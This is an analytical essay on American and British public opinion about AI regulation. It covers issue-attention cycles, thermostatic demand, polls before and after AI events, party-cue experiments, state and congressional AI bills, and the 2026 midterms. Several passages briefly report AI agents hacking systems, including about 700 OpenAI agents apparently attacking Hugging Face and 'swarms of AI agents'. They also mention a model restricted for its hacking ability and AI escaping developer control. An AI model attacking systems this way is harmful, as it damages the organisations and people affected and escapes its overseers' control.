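In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a problem exists but few people notice it. In the second, a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem. In the third, people realize how much a solution would cost, and in the fourth, many lose interest. In the long final stage, the issue attracts attention only now and then, although the laws and agencies that the alarm produced continue to operate.

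Downs thought an issue would follow this course if most people did not suffer from the problem themselves, if its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention. AI safety meets the first two conditions, but the third is less certain because AI stays in the news.

Gun violence fits the cycle well. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody mentioned guns just before the Parkland shooting. A record 13 percent did the next month, and the figure soon fell. Support for stricter laws also fell, but only from 67 to 61 percent, so most people still favored them after they had stopped treating the issue as urgent.

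Public attention and opinion diverged more sharply on nuclear power, where opposition grew in the early 1980s, after the alarm over Three Mile Island had passed. Downs's cycle describes attention, which can fade while opinion settles at a new level or even keeps moving in the direction of the shock. A legislator who waits for the headlines to stop may face less pressure to pass a law even though support for it has not fallen.

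### The public as a thermostat

Support for more regulation can also fall because people got some of what they wanted. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In this model,

demand for more policy = preferred level − current level

Suppose the public's average preferred level of AI regulation is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and existing law provides 30. Congress then passes a testing law that raises the level to 55:

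before the law: 70 − 30 = 40

after the law: 70 − 55 = 15

Demand has fallen by more than half although nobody has changed their mind, and in a poll this could look like a collapse in support. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 10 prefer a regulation level of 10, 30 prefer 50 and 60 prefer 90, which gives an average of 70. Before the law, 90 of them would say that government regulates AI too little. Afterwards only 60 would say so, and the 30 who prefer 50 would now say "too much".

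If many independents were in that middle group, their answers would change the most. An analyst could then conclude that independents have unstable opinions, even though they had wanted a level of 50 all along.

Wlezien tested the thermostatic model on American opinion about government spending. In 1980 more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on defense. By 1982, after large increases in the military budget, fewer than a third did. Changes in the perceived Soviet threat also affected the answers, so the model explains only part of the drop.

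When support for stricter gun laws falls after a new law passes, it is hard to tell whether the law satisfied people or their attention faded. Support fell 9 points between June and October 2022, and in that period Congress passed its first major gun safety law in nearly thirty years. That law may have satisfied some people, but support also fell 9 points after Sandy Hook, when the Senate rejected new federal limits. Fading attention can therefore produce a fall of that size even without new federal limits.

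Most of the AI questions that pollsters repeat could lead to this mistake. They are about whether government should do "more", or has done "too little" or "enough", so the meaning of each answer changes when the law does. A question about a fixed policy, such as whether companies should have to test powerful models before release, would keep its meaning. If support for testing held steady after a testing law passed while demand for "more regulation" fell, the fall would probably be a thermostatic response to the new law.

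A shock can increase demand for more regulation by raising the level people prefer or by persuading them that existing safeguards are weaker than they thought. Demand here is the gap between the level someone prefers and the level she believes is in place. If someone who prefers a level of 70 believed that the current level was 40 and learns that it is 30, her demand rises from 30 to 40 while her preference stays the same.

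Demand for regulation may also rise if AI advances but the law doesn't change, because the same rules may seem less adequate for more powerful systems. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans said in March 2026 that government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025.

### ChatGPT: a rise that came later

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on American opinion of AI are rare, and matched polls from just before and after an event are even rarer. The closest polls to this for the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, are the annual Pew surveys that Park reports, in which concern about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023.

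The jump is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone. Pew carried out its 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and concern had hardly changed by then. It rose at some point in the next eight months, during which ChatGPT spread to millions more people, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, and prominent researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction.

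The surveys can't separate these influences, but they suggest that a new product changed opinion gradually, as people used it and heard others argue about it. No comparable pair of polls shows what happened to support for regulation.

### Claude Mythos Preview: the same people, asked twice

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The best available comparison of opinion before and after comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers interviews from February 17 to March 20 and from June 16 to July 19. In all, 1,241 people took part both times.

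The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent. Among those who took part twice, the average rise was 3.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1. Support for regulation may therefore have grown slightly or stayed the same, but a large swing in either direction is unlikely.

Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose much more, from 49 to 61 percent. The Mythos restriction is an unlikely cause, since it had nothing to do with where companies build. Opinion on one AI policy can evidently change quickly while opinion on another hardly changes, even among the same people.

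Mythos was probably not a shock to the general public, either. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 percent before the announcement and 76 percent after. Anthropic also chose the date of the announcement, and four months is long enough for many other events to have affected opinion.

In Annenberg's survey, the correlation between people's answers in the two interviews was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centers. Annenberg did not report the correlation for regulation, and two interviews are too few to show how much of the inconsistency came from real changes of mind.

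### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible. In August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that investigators had found about 700 agents, while earlier accounts had assumed one or two.

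When news arrives in stages, researchers have no single date that separates "before" from "after". The Annenberg interviews ended two days before OpenAI's confirmation, so they could serve as the "before" measurement if the center asks the same people again.

The most closely matched polls are about the pace of AI. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. When YouGov polled again on July 25–27, within a week of OpenAI's confirmation, 63 percent thought so. The table shows these results alongside Annenberg's.

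| | Too little regulation, before and after Mythos | AI advancing too quickly, before and after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77% → 80% | 71% → 68% |
| Independents | 61% → 61% | 59% → 65% |
| Republicans | 53% → 58% | 66% → 56% |
| All | 65% → 68% | 65% → 63% |

Independents' views did not change in one comparison and changed less than Republicans' in the other. If YouGov interviewed about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a change would be roughly 8 points after weighting. The 6-point rise among independents would be within that margin and could be chance, while the 10-point fall among Republicans would slightly exceed it. A fall is a strange reaction to a break-in by AI agents, and something else in those eight weeks may have caused it.

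Annenberg's 61 percent for independents in the spring also differs from the 72 percent in its earlier release, probably because the later report's independents include people who did not give a party. This 11-point difference is larger than the change among independents after either event.

Filling the gaps with other polls could again create a false swing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent in February. YouGov found 71 percent in early May, but its question differed slightly from the one it asked three weeks later.

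Two Quinnipiac polls allow a longer comparison that covers both 2026 events. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 53 percent did. The share had risen 11 points in the year before March, without any single event of this kind.

The September poll also found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac's March poll had asked a different question about regulation, so this result cannot show whether the break-in raised support. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August, 59 percent wanted strict regulation. It also reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent,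 but that rise took nearly two years. No British pollster appears to have asked the same question about regulation shortly before and after any of the three events.

Many Americans may not have followed the story. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI on small groups in August and found that telling people about Hugging Face made catastrophic risk more plausible to them. Conservatives in the groups grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about present problems and future risks. Focus groups can't measure national opinion, and these participants heard a prepared case for concern. But the result suggests that the event could persuade people who learned about it, even if too few people heard about it to change the polls.

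Salience is harder to judge. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 6 percent of registered voters put AI among their top two issues in a poll that ended on June 3. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that voters in a September poll ranked it last of 13 issues. That September poll was for a group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate known for clashing with the AI industry, and such a group would have had little reason to want that result.

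Navigator's repeated question did show AI becoming a higher priority, but most of the rise came in September and October. If the break-in had directly caused the rise, the largest increase should have come by August. Later revelations, political arguments and campaign coverage are at least as likely to have caused it.

### When shocks repeat

A single shock that fades leaves little behind, but several in the same direction can keep opinion high. Suppose each AI incident raises support for regulation by 10 points, and half of the accumulated gain fades before the next one:

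| Incident | Gain just after it | Gain left before the next |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 + 10 = 15 | 7.5 |
| Third | 7.5 + 10 = 17.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | 20 | 10 |

Support would keep rising and falling by 10 points, but around a higher level than at the start. A pollster who asked only once a year, just before each incident, would see a steady rise and miss the swings. If the incidents stopped, the whole gain would eventually disappear.

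Gun control has followed a similar path. In Gallup's October polls, support for stricter laws was 43 percent in 2011 and 47 percent in 2014, but 56 or 57 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024. Repeated shootings may have raised the level to which support returns. But Democrats also became more united on guns over this period, which could have raised that level even if the shootings had no lasting effect.

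Repetition can also change how people interpret an event. They may dismiss a first AI break-in as one company's mistake but see a third as evidence that nobody can control the technology. They may also get used to such news, particularly if the incidents do them no visible harm. Each incident gives politicians another chance to blame their opponents, so a series of shocks could divide the public by party even if each one strengthened the case for regulation.

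## Experiments: what happens when a party takes a side

If an AI incident led one party to blame the other, the two parties' supporters might start to disagree about regulation. Polls would show the disagreement but not its cause. People might be copying their leaders, reacting to the incident itself, or choosing a party that already agreed with them. Experiments can isolate the leaders' influence. Those on other issues show that people often move toward their party's position, usually by a modest amount. No published experiment appears to have tested this on AI safety regulation.

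### How a party-cue experiment works

Researchers describe the same policy to everyone but tell only some people, chosen at random, which party or leader supports or opposes it. Because chance decides who sees this party cue, the groups should otherwise be alike, and any sizeable difference in their answers should come from the cue. For example, if 61 percent of Republicans support mandatory AI testing when they read nothing about the parties, but 53 percent do when told that Republican leaders oppose it, the cue has lowered support by 8 points.

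Parties mostly support policies that their voters already like, which makes loyalty hard to distinguish from agreement. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) got around this problem by studying responses to Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as abortion, guns and the minimum wage. They divided a representative sample of 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group answered policy questions that did not mention Trump, a second first read that he supported the liberal position, and a third first read that he supported the conservative one.

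Many people followed Trump whether the question said he held a liberal or a conservative position. The most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from BYU, the researchers' university, notes that even conservative Republicans became more likely to support a liberal policy when they read that Trump did.

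This fits the prediction that strong identifiers will change their views most if the parties take sides on AI. But Trump may have more personal influence over his supporters than most politicians. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* notes that Barber and Pope also found that cues from Barack Obama influenced Democrats, though the evidence for Trump's cues was stronger. The questions also said very little about each policy, so people had little information besides the cue.

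### Cues compete with other information

In his 2011 experiments, John Bullock gave participants more information about the policy. They read a news report about changes to a state health program for the poor, and Bullock varied both what the changes would do and which party's legislators supported them. The policy details affected participants' attitudes at least as much as the party cues did.

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes two large experiments in which Ryan McKay and a colleague gave some American adults factual details of a policy and put others in conditions that required more mental effort. The details weakened the influence of party cues, but the extra effort made no measurable difference. Voters who know only which party wrote an AI bill may therefore follow their own party just as readily when they think hard about the bill.

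News reports usually contain both policy details and party cues. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025, American Journal of Political Science) used two versions of 70 real articles about political proposals, one with the party cues and one without. In experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on policy opinions. Cues in real news are often subtler than those researchers write, and the articles give readers other reasons to support or oppose a proposal.

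Skytte's results are the best guide to how a single article about a party's position on an AI bill would affect opinion. Months of coverage could have a larger effect. Experiments can also understate a party's influence when participants already know where it stands. If learning a party's position moves people by 15 points, but 60 percent of participants already knew it and had adjusted their views, the experiment will show an average effect of 0.40 × 15 = 6 points.

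This should be less of a problem for AI, because fewer people know where the parties stand. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that compared Harris with Trump, 24 percent of Americans said she would have handled AI regulation about the same as he had, the largest share for any issue. A clear statement from a party leader would be news to many of these people, so it might change opinion more than a similar statement on taxes or guns.

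### When real parties changed position

Parties seldom reverse themselves on a major issue, and researchers rarely have a survey running when they do. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) uses a Danish survey that was running during such a reversal in 2010 and 2011. The researchers had expected the financial crisis to force changes in welfare policy, so they asked a panel about several possible cuts before any party had proposed them. They interviewed the same people five times in all.

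The governing Liberal Party and its ally, the Danish People's Party, then backed cutting the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two. Later the prime minister, who led the Liberals, proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow* reports the average support among these parties' voters on a scale from 0 to 1.

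| Proposal | Voters of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the unemployment benefit period | Liberals and Danish People's Party | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Abolish early retirement | Liberals | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Supporters of the parties that had reversed position moved by around 15 points on both issues compared with other parties' voters, whose views did not change. Vote switching cannot explain the change, because the researchers followed the same people throughout.

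These figures are average positions on a scale, so a 15-point rise does not mean that 15 percent of people switched sides. Both averages were above the middle of the scale before the rise, but Slothuus and Bisgaard found that some supporters went from opposing the cuts to favoring them.

The economic crisis might have persuaded the parties' voters as well as their leaders, since the parties' new positions were not randomly assigned. The timing makes this less likely, because less than two months passed between the interviews before and after one of the announcements. Any other cause would also have had to change these voters' opinions without changing anyone else's.

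*Party over pocketbook*, a related experiment by Slothuus and Bisgaard, found that party cues moved opinion at least as much as in earlier research, even when people had a personal stake in the policy. But the cues did not lead people to go against their own interests. That limit might protect support for rules that save jobs. It would protect support for a testing law less, since few voters can tell whether such a law would leave them better or worse off.

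*Do voters follow?* used a four-wave panel to study the Norwegian government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Party cues had a modest effect as the proposal became prominent, and when a party changed its position on this highly salient issue, its voters did not automatically change theirs.

The Danish welfare schemes were prominent too, so salience alone cannot explain the different results. The results may differ because a begging ban is an easy issue in Carmines and Stimson's sense, while the right length of a benefit period is a hard one. If so, voters might ignore their party on whether AI should be tested but follow it on the details.

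### The other party can be persuasive too

The predicted split over AI depends partly on people rejecting whatever the other party supports, which they don't always do. Anthony Fowler and William Howell found that partisans moved toward the positions of both parties' leaders. *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?* (Hertz, 2021) repeated their minimum wage experiment with 1,210 partisans and added two other issues. Participants read the positions of Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, and Mitch McConnell, a Republican, then gave the amount they preferred.

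For each extra dollar that their own party's leader wanted in the minimum wage, people wanted 22 cents more. They also wanted 22 cents more for each extra dollar that the other party's leader wanted. If these effects are the same for both parties,

change in party gap = (effect of own leader − effect of other leader) × distance between the leaders

With the leaders $5 apart, the change is (0.22 − 0.22) × $5 = 0, so their disagreement would not have divided their supporters any further.

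Results differed on other issues. After Hertz removed extreme answers, people's preferred size for an infrastructure bill rose by $433 billion when their own party's leader wanted an extra $1 trillion, and by $239 billion when the other party's leader did. A $1 trillion disagreement between the leaders would therefore widen the gap between the two parties' supporters by $194 billion. On national security spending, only the position of people's own party leader had a statistically significant effect.

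Part of this may have little to do with politics. People who are unsure of an amount tend to answer close to any number they have just seen, whoever suggested it. A vote on an AI testing bill is yes or no, so there is no middle figure to choose. Still, the results show that a Democrat's support for a policy does not necessarily turn Republicans against it.

### When voters think money bought the position

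Both the AI industry and groups that favor safety rules spend heavily on American campaigns, so voters may suspect the motives behind any party's position on AI. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison (2021) tested whether such suspicions make people less likely to follow their party's position. Participants read about a proposal either to move air traffic control to a private nonprofit agency or to change state taxes. Some also read that their party supported the proposal, and others read that their party supported it because of lobbying or donations.

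Across three experiments with about 5,050 partisans, the party cue alone raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Information about lobbying or donations cut the effect roughly in half, whether or not the proposal was typical of the party, and whether the pressure came from companies, unions or unnamed interest groups. Some of these differences, however, were too small to distinguish from chance.

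In one experiment, people who learned about the money still expected good results from the proposal about as much as those who saw only the party cue. They seem to have objected to how the party reached its position as well as to the policy. In two of the experiments, Robison told another group that the party had consulted experts and the public, which generally made the party more persuasive.

If opinion on AI worked the same way, an attack on industry donations could limit how much a party reduced support for regulation, and an 8-point fall among its voters would become a 4-point fall. But the same attack could also be used against supporters of regulation. Democrats became less willing to follow their party even when they read that labor unions had influenced it, so money from AI safety groups might also make a party less convincing.

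In Robison's fourth experiment, in September 2020, information about donations did not clearly weaken the effect of the party cue. The cue raised support by 12 points on its own and by 10 points alongside the information, a difference that could easily be chance. The presidential campaign was then at its height, and people may have been more eager to defend their side. Voters also hear most about campaign money at such times. With all four experiments combined, the information still cut the cue's effect in half, from 8 points to 4.

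Accusations about AI money will also often come from political opponents. The accusations in Robison's experiments came from watchdog groups or a nonpartisan analyst, whom partisans probably find easier to believe.

### How the parties can divide while total support barely falls

In October 2026, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation of AI. Suppose Democratic leaders then campaign for a testing law and Republican leaders campaign against it. Support for more regulation rises by 6 points among Democrats and falls by 10 among Republicans. With equal numbers of each, the results would be

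| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 74% | 80% | +6 |
| Republicans | 61% | 51% | −10 |
| Average | 67.5% | 65.5% | −2 |
| Party gap | 13 points | 29 points | +16 |

The average changes by (6 − 10) / 2 = −2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each. A newspaper that reported only the total would say opinion was stable, even though the party gap had more than doubled. Republican legislators would notice, because their own voters would have gone from clear support to an almost even split.

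The 10-point fall is an assumption. Skytte's results suggest that a single news article would cause a much smaller fall, while a determined campaign by party leaders could have an effect closer to the 15 points found in Denmark. Support might also fall in only one party. If Democrats stayed at 74 percent while Republicans dropped to 51, the average would fall by 5 points.

If both parties instead supported regulation, party loyalty would raise support on each side and leave the gap much as it was. Slothuus makes a similar point about Denmark, where broad agreement between the parties during the coronavirus pandemic helped prevent the kind of public division seen in the United States. Whether strong party ties divide the public therefore depends on what the leaders support.

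### What cues do to people with no party

Researchers usually leave independents out of these experiments because independents have no party to follow. Robison included them in one experiment and found no evidence that party cues or information about lobbying affected their opinions. The group was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Robison counted independents who lean toward a party as partisans, as Hertz's analysis did.

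If the finding holds, it reverses the dealignment argument, because people without party ties would have the most stable opinions when the parties took sides. They would make little difference to the national total, however. Suppose the public is 45 percent Democrats, 45 percent Republicans and 10 percent independents, counting leaners as partisans, and 56 percent of the independents support regulation throughout. With the same changes among partisans as before,

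support before = (0.45 × 74) + (0.45 × 61) + (0.10 × 56) ≈ 66.4 percent

support after = (0.45 × 80) + (0.45 × 51) + (0.10 × 56) ≈ 64.6 percent

The total falls by 1.8 points instead of 2. Even if independents' support also fell by 10 points, the total would drop by only 1 more point.

An experiment that shows people a cue once may also miss how party conflict reaches independents. When parties disagree about AI, news coverage and advertising will carry more arguments from both sides. Under Zaller's model, this should unsettle independents more than partisans. Robison suggests that stories about lobbying could also turn independents against proposals from either party, though the experiment had too few independents to test this properly.

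### Experiments on AI regulation so far

Researchers have begun to run experiments on AI regulation, but they have varied the policy rather than the parties behind it. In the largest recent one, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in the United States and the United Kingdom. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. The proposals aimed to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

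A proposal's purpose mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. Since people chose exactly half of the proposals they saw, the shares were about 56 and 44 percent.

These shares understate how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so it could not affect the choice. If x is the share of people who chose safety when the purposes differed,

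0.56 = (0.43 × 0.50) + (0.57 × x), so x ≈ 0.61

About three in five therefore preferred safety, a smaller majority than the 80 percent of American voters who put protecting the public first in the Fox News poll. The United States and Britain had some of the strongest preferences for safety, so averaging over seven countries explains part of the difference. People also had to weigh safety against other features, and the main results include respondents who failed an attention check, some of whom may have chosen almost at random.

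Left-right ideology made no difference, either to these choices or to general support for regulating AI. People on the left were no keener on rules written by governments, though Lundgren and Tallberg had expected them to be. This suggests that AI regulation had not yet become part of the usual argument between left and right. It does not show that voters would resist a party's lead, because the survey measured ideology from views on economic equality, ownership and the role of government, and respondents read nothing about where any party stood.

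People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. Politicians might therefore influence opinion without taking a position on any bill, by persuading their supporters that AI is more or less dangerous than they thought. Testing this would require an experiment that varied what leaders said about the risks.

A survey reported in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor four kinds of moderation of AI systems, including measures for safety and against bias. These views resemble what the parties' leaders say, but without random assignment, the survey cannot show whether supporters followed their leaders or people who wanted stricter controls were drawn to these parties.

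In an experiment on party cues, researchers would ask everyone about the same policy, such as a law requiring companies to test powerful AI systems before release. They would first record each person's party, then randomly assign each person to read one of four descriptions of the policy.

| What people read about the parties | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Support without a cue |
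| Democrats support the law and Republicans oppose it | Whether the parties divide along the expected lines |
| Republicans support the law and Democrats oppose it | Whether people follow their party in either direction |
| Both parties support the law | Whether agreement raises support in both parties |

Researchers could give some people in each group arguments about safety and competition with China, to see whether the cues then had less effect. They could tell others in each group who the parties' donors were. Interviewing everyone again a month later would show whether the effects lasted.

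The experiment would also need many people who lean toward neither party. Suppose opinion is evenly split and a cue changes support by 8 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the number of independents in each group would have to be

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.08² ≈ 613

Four groups would require about 2,450 of them. An ordinary sample would need about 24,500 people to include that many, twice as many as in Skytte's sample.

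## Legislatures and elections: what parties and voters have done about AI

No published experiment has shown how a party cue would change support for AI safety regulation. But legislators have been voting on AI bills since 2019, and their conduct shows whether voters have a party line to follow. Politicians from rival parties have often agreed that AI needs rules but disagreed about what the rules should require. In the 2026 midterm elections, American candidates fought over data centers more than any other part of AI policy.

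### State legislators: general agreement, specific disputes

Before the parties had settled positions on AI, Democratic and Republican state legislators gave similar answers to general questions about it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 replies from 44 states. Sixty-five percent thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address.

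Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to regulate AI. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of giving government more staff and expertise in AI.

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans replied, so chance alone could produce a large gap between them:

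margin = 1.96 × √(0.25/43 + 0.25/84) ≈ 0.184, or 18 points

The 29-point gap on formal regulation is well beyond that. But the survey could easily have missed a real 10-point gap on whether to start regulating, so it is better evidence of where the parties differed than of where they agreed.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI laws passed in three states. In Illinois, they compared a 2019 law with a later amendment to it.

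| Measure | What it did | How legislators voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of software that courts use to decide whom to release before trial | Unanimously in favor |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews | Both parties in favor |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers who rely on AI to choose whom to interview report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
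| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | On party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

They used these cases to identify four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party dispute. One is how a bill's supporters define the problem. In Idaho, supporters first argued that the courts' software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software worked, and legislators removed a requirement to show that it was unbiased. After that, the bill had no opponents.

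Support can also depend on the choice of policy tool. Illinois Republicans accepted a requirement to notify applicants, but some considered a requirement to report statistics too heavy a burden on small businesses, even though the amendment had no penalties.

Who takes part also matters. When Colorado debated insurance in 2021, insurers and chambers of commerce testified on one side, civil rights and consumer groups on the other, and no academics appeared. A year later, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them. Businesses can also push for regulation. Bail companies helped write the Idaho law because the courts' software threatened their trade.

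The last trigger is a bill's policy area. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep the debate over it from becoming a familiar argument about crime.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties had less room to agree as legislators tied AI to issues already associated with one party, such as racial justice. Lobbying by AI developers also became better organized, and bills moved from requiring simple notices to imposing stronger duties. Some of the early agreement may have been shallow, since a Republican could accept a notification rule to head off a stricter law while a Democrat voted for the same rule as a step toward one.

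The study covers only measures that passed, so it leaves out bills that party conflict may have blocked. None of the laws concerned catastrophic risks from advanced AI. AI safety regulation has some advantages in this account, since a system that escapes its developer's control is a new kind of problem that isn't associated with any party. But mandatory testing under a federal agency is formal regulation, which most Republican legislators in the survey did not favor. None of the four triggers depends on how many voters identify with a party, so legislators can divide over AI whether or not dealignment continues.

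### Congress: Republicans on both sides

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The vote shows that few Republican senators were willing to defend the block on its own, but not that nearly all senators supported regulation. The House had already passed the block as part of the larger bill, with only Republican votes, and Republican senators were negotiating over a shorter version until shortly before the vote. Ted Cruz, the block's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after those talks failed. Some of the block's opponents mainly wanted to preserve state laws that protect children and musicians.

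The Trump administration kept trying to limit state AI rules. Vice President Vance had told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that the order worried officials in California, the state with the most such laws. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

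In Congress, members of both parties have written AI bills together. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of leading developers, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

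In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Legislators could therefore vote against the act because they oppose regulation or because they want to keep stricter state laws, and these motives could not be distinguished from the roll call alone.

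Members of both parties made more joint efforts in September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, connected these efforts to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal program for evaluating AI systems. In their letter, they cited recent hacking by swarms of AI agents. These incidents may have moved some legislators to act, although polls showed no clear jump in public support for regulation. In the House, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu had a bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could activate.

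Republican leaders were much less willing to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after Election Day, and said Congress should not smother innovation. Trump went further and called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

That post was a strong cue from a party leader, and Navigator Research's October poll offers a rough test of its effect. About three weeks after the post, Republicans' support for more regulation was no lower than the previous December, although their feelings about AI itself had become much warmer in a month. Some may have accepted Trump's optimism about the technology without changing their view of regulation. But there is no measure of Republican support for regulation from just before the post, so we can't rule out a smaller effect. Republicans also heard a different message from Hawley,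 Obernolte and other members of their party.

### Britain: a promise without a clear party divide

British voters have seen even less party conflict over AI. In 2023 the Conservative government left AI to existing regulators rather than pass a general law, but it founded a public institute to test advanced models for dangers. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, Labour said it would seek such legislation, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

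Members of several parties pressed the government to regulate AI. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, twice introduced his own bill to create an AI authority. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

This record is consistent with the claim that AI is not firmly tied to any party. Labour supporters can cite either the manifesto to support testing laws or the delay to oppose them. Britain has had no equivalent yet of the American midterms, since its next general election isn't due until 2029, and any effect of its high rate of vote switching on AI policy remains untested.

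### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers had helped them, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) noted that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters that data centers were a top issue. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, thought the election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of that issue people could see. The polls can support either reading because their results depend heavily on the question asked.

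| Poll | What voters had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Those positions influenced their vote, when "not at all" was offered first | 33% |
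| TrueDot, most important issue | Data centers, from a list of 15 issues | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| New York Times/Siena | AI or data centers were most important, in their own words | Under 0.5% |

The Cygnal figure comes from the head of that Republican polling firm, quoted in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The New York Times/Siena figure comes from *Was this the AI election?* (October 2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Lundry reports the other figures.

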